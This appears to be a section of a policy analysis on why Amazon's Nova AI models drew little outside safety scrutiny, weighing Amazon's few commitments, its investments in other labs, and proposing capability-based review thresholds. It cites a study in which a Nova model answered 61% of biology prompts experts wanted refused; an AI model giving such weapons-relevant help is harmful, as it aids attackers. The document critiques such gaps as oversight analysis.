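Outsiders find it easiest to criticise a company for something simple, such as a broken promise or a missing document, like the model card xAI failed to publish for Grok 4. Amazon published verdicts on launch day for Premier and the main Nova 2 text models, so critics had no such gap to point to. The problems are harder to see, and include a radiological finding that appeared eight weeks after launch and a virology score above the experts' average that Amazon did not comment on.

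Amazon also had fewer promises to break. A company that promises less can attract less criticism than one that promises more and then retreats, even if their final commitments are similar. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or withdrawing commitments to pause if their models approached danger levels, but Amazon never promised to pause development. Amazon also seems to have published only one version of its framework, so nobody can compare an old text with a weaker new one, as Stelling and colleagues did for other companies.

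This explanation is persuasive but partly circular. Amazon avoided a scandal in part because few people examined its papers closely. The radiological result, for example, was public from January 2026. So the lack of a scandal is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Whether the investments reduce the scrutiny

Amazon's investments could reduce scrutiny of Nova. Critics might criticize a company less when it funds much of the industry, or assume that Anthropic's safety work covers Amazon too. Amazon might also have put less effort into Nova because it already had a share in stronger models, which would have kept Nova off the leaderboards that raters use.

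There is little sign that critics go easy on Amazon. Stanford has rated Amazon in every edition of its index, including the one with the record low score. METR has publicly disputed part of a risk report by Anthropic. People who depend on Amazon for funding or computing power could still be quietly reluctant to criticize it, but no one has documented this.

Comparing Amazon with other investors also suggests that its investments are not the main cause. Google has invested in Anthropic too, yet all four ratings include it, and a late report on its Gemini 2.5 model led to scrutiny from British lawmakers, as Stanford (2025) noted. Microsoft, a long-standing investor in OpenAI, is missing from the Future of Life Institute's index, as Amazon is. The difference seems to be that Google has a leading model of its own and Microsoft does not. These are only two cases, but they are hard to explain if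 investing in a rival is what keeps a company from being scrutinized.

An indirect effect is more plausible. If Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI made it content with cheap, useful models of its own, they reduced scrutiny by helping to keep Nova's capability below the level at which raters take notice. Nothing public shows how the partnerships affected Nova's budget, so although the investments clearly coincide with the low scrutiny, they have not been shown to cause it.

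Ergo offers a partial test of why Nova gets so little scrutiny. Amazon released Ergo while it held both investments, so if outsiders examine it much more closely than they did Nova, the investments cannot be what kept them away from Nova. That result would not show how much of the difference came from capability and how much from open weights, since Ergo differs from Nova in both.

### Whether less scrutiny is what Nova deserves

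The limited scrutiny of Nova is arguably reasonable. Skilled testers are scarce, and testing Nova takes time they could spend on a model that can find thousands of software flaws. A model that fails at simple research tasks needs less inspection than one that might automate a laboratory. If stronger models can do every dangerous thing Nova can, examining them covers most of the risk.

This is a good argument for testing Nova less often and less expensively. It is nearly conclusive for AI research risks, but it has three weaknesses for weapons and cyberattacks.

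The first is that raters choose which models to test by rank, but danger depends on absolute ability. As the field improves, a model can fall down the leaderboard and still be more dangerous than last year's leader. A rule based only on rank would have missed both Nova 2 Lite's virology score and its radiological uplift.

The second weakness is that a user's access to dangerous help depends on refusals as well as ability. Nemesys's study of Premier found that the model directly answered 61% of the biology prompts that experts wanted it to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of such answers were useful to an attacker. Suppose also that a stronger model gave useful answers 90% of the time but answered only 20% of the prompts. The share of prompts that led to useful help would be

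$$0.61 \times 0.60 \approx 37\% \quad \text{for the weaker model, and} \quad 0.20 \times 0.90 = 18\% \quad \text{for the stronger one.}$$

The weaker model would be twice as helpful to someone who asked each question once. The comparison changes if the attacker keeps rephrasing the question until the stronger model answers, or needs help that only the stronger model can provide. Even so, a model's low place on a leaderboard is not enough to determine how much scrutiny its safeguards need.

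The third weakness concerns the company rather than the model. Outsiders learn how a developer handles bad news by watching it handle small problems before a large one arrives. Nova was a low-stakes opportunity to ask Amazon how it combines four results into one verdict and whether it tests with the filters off. Few people asked before Amazon released Ergo, which it cannot recall.

Scrutiny would be more proportionate if it depended on a model's absolute ability as well as its rank. For example, outside raters could examine any model that beats human experts on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if twenty other models score higher. They would not need an uplift study each time. They could read the developer's technical report and ask the developer to explain any surprising result, which would take days. For Nova 2 Lite, this would have raised the radiological question almost immediately.
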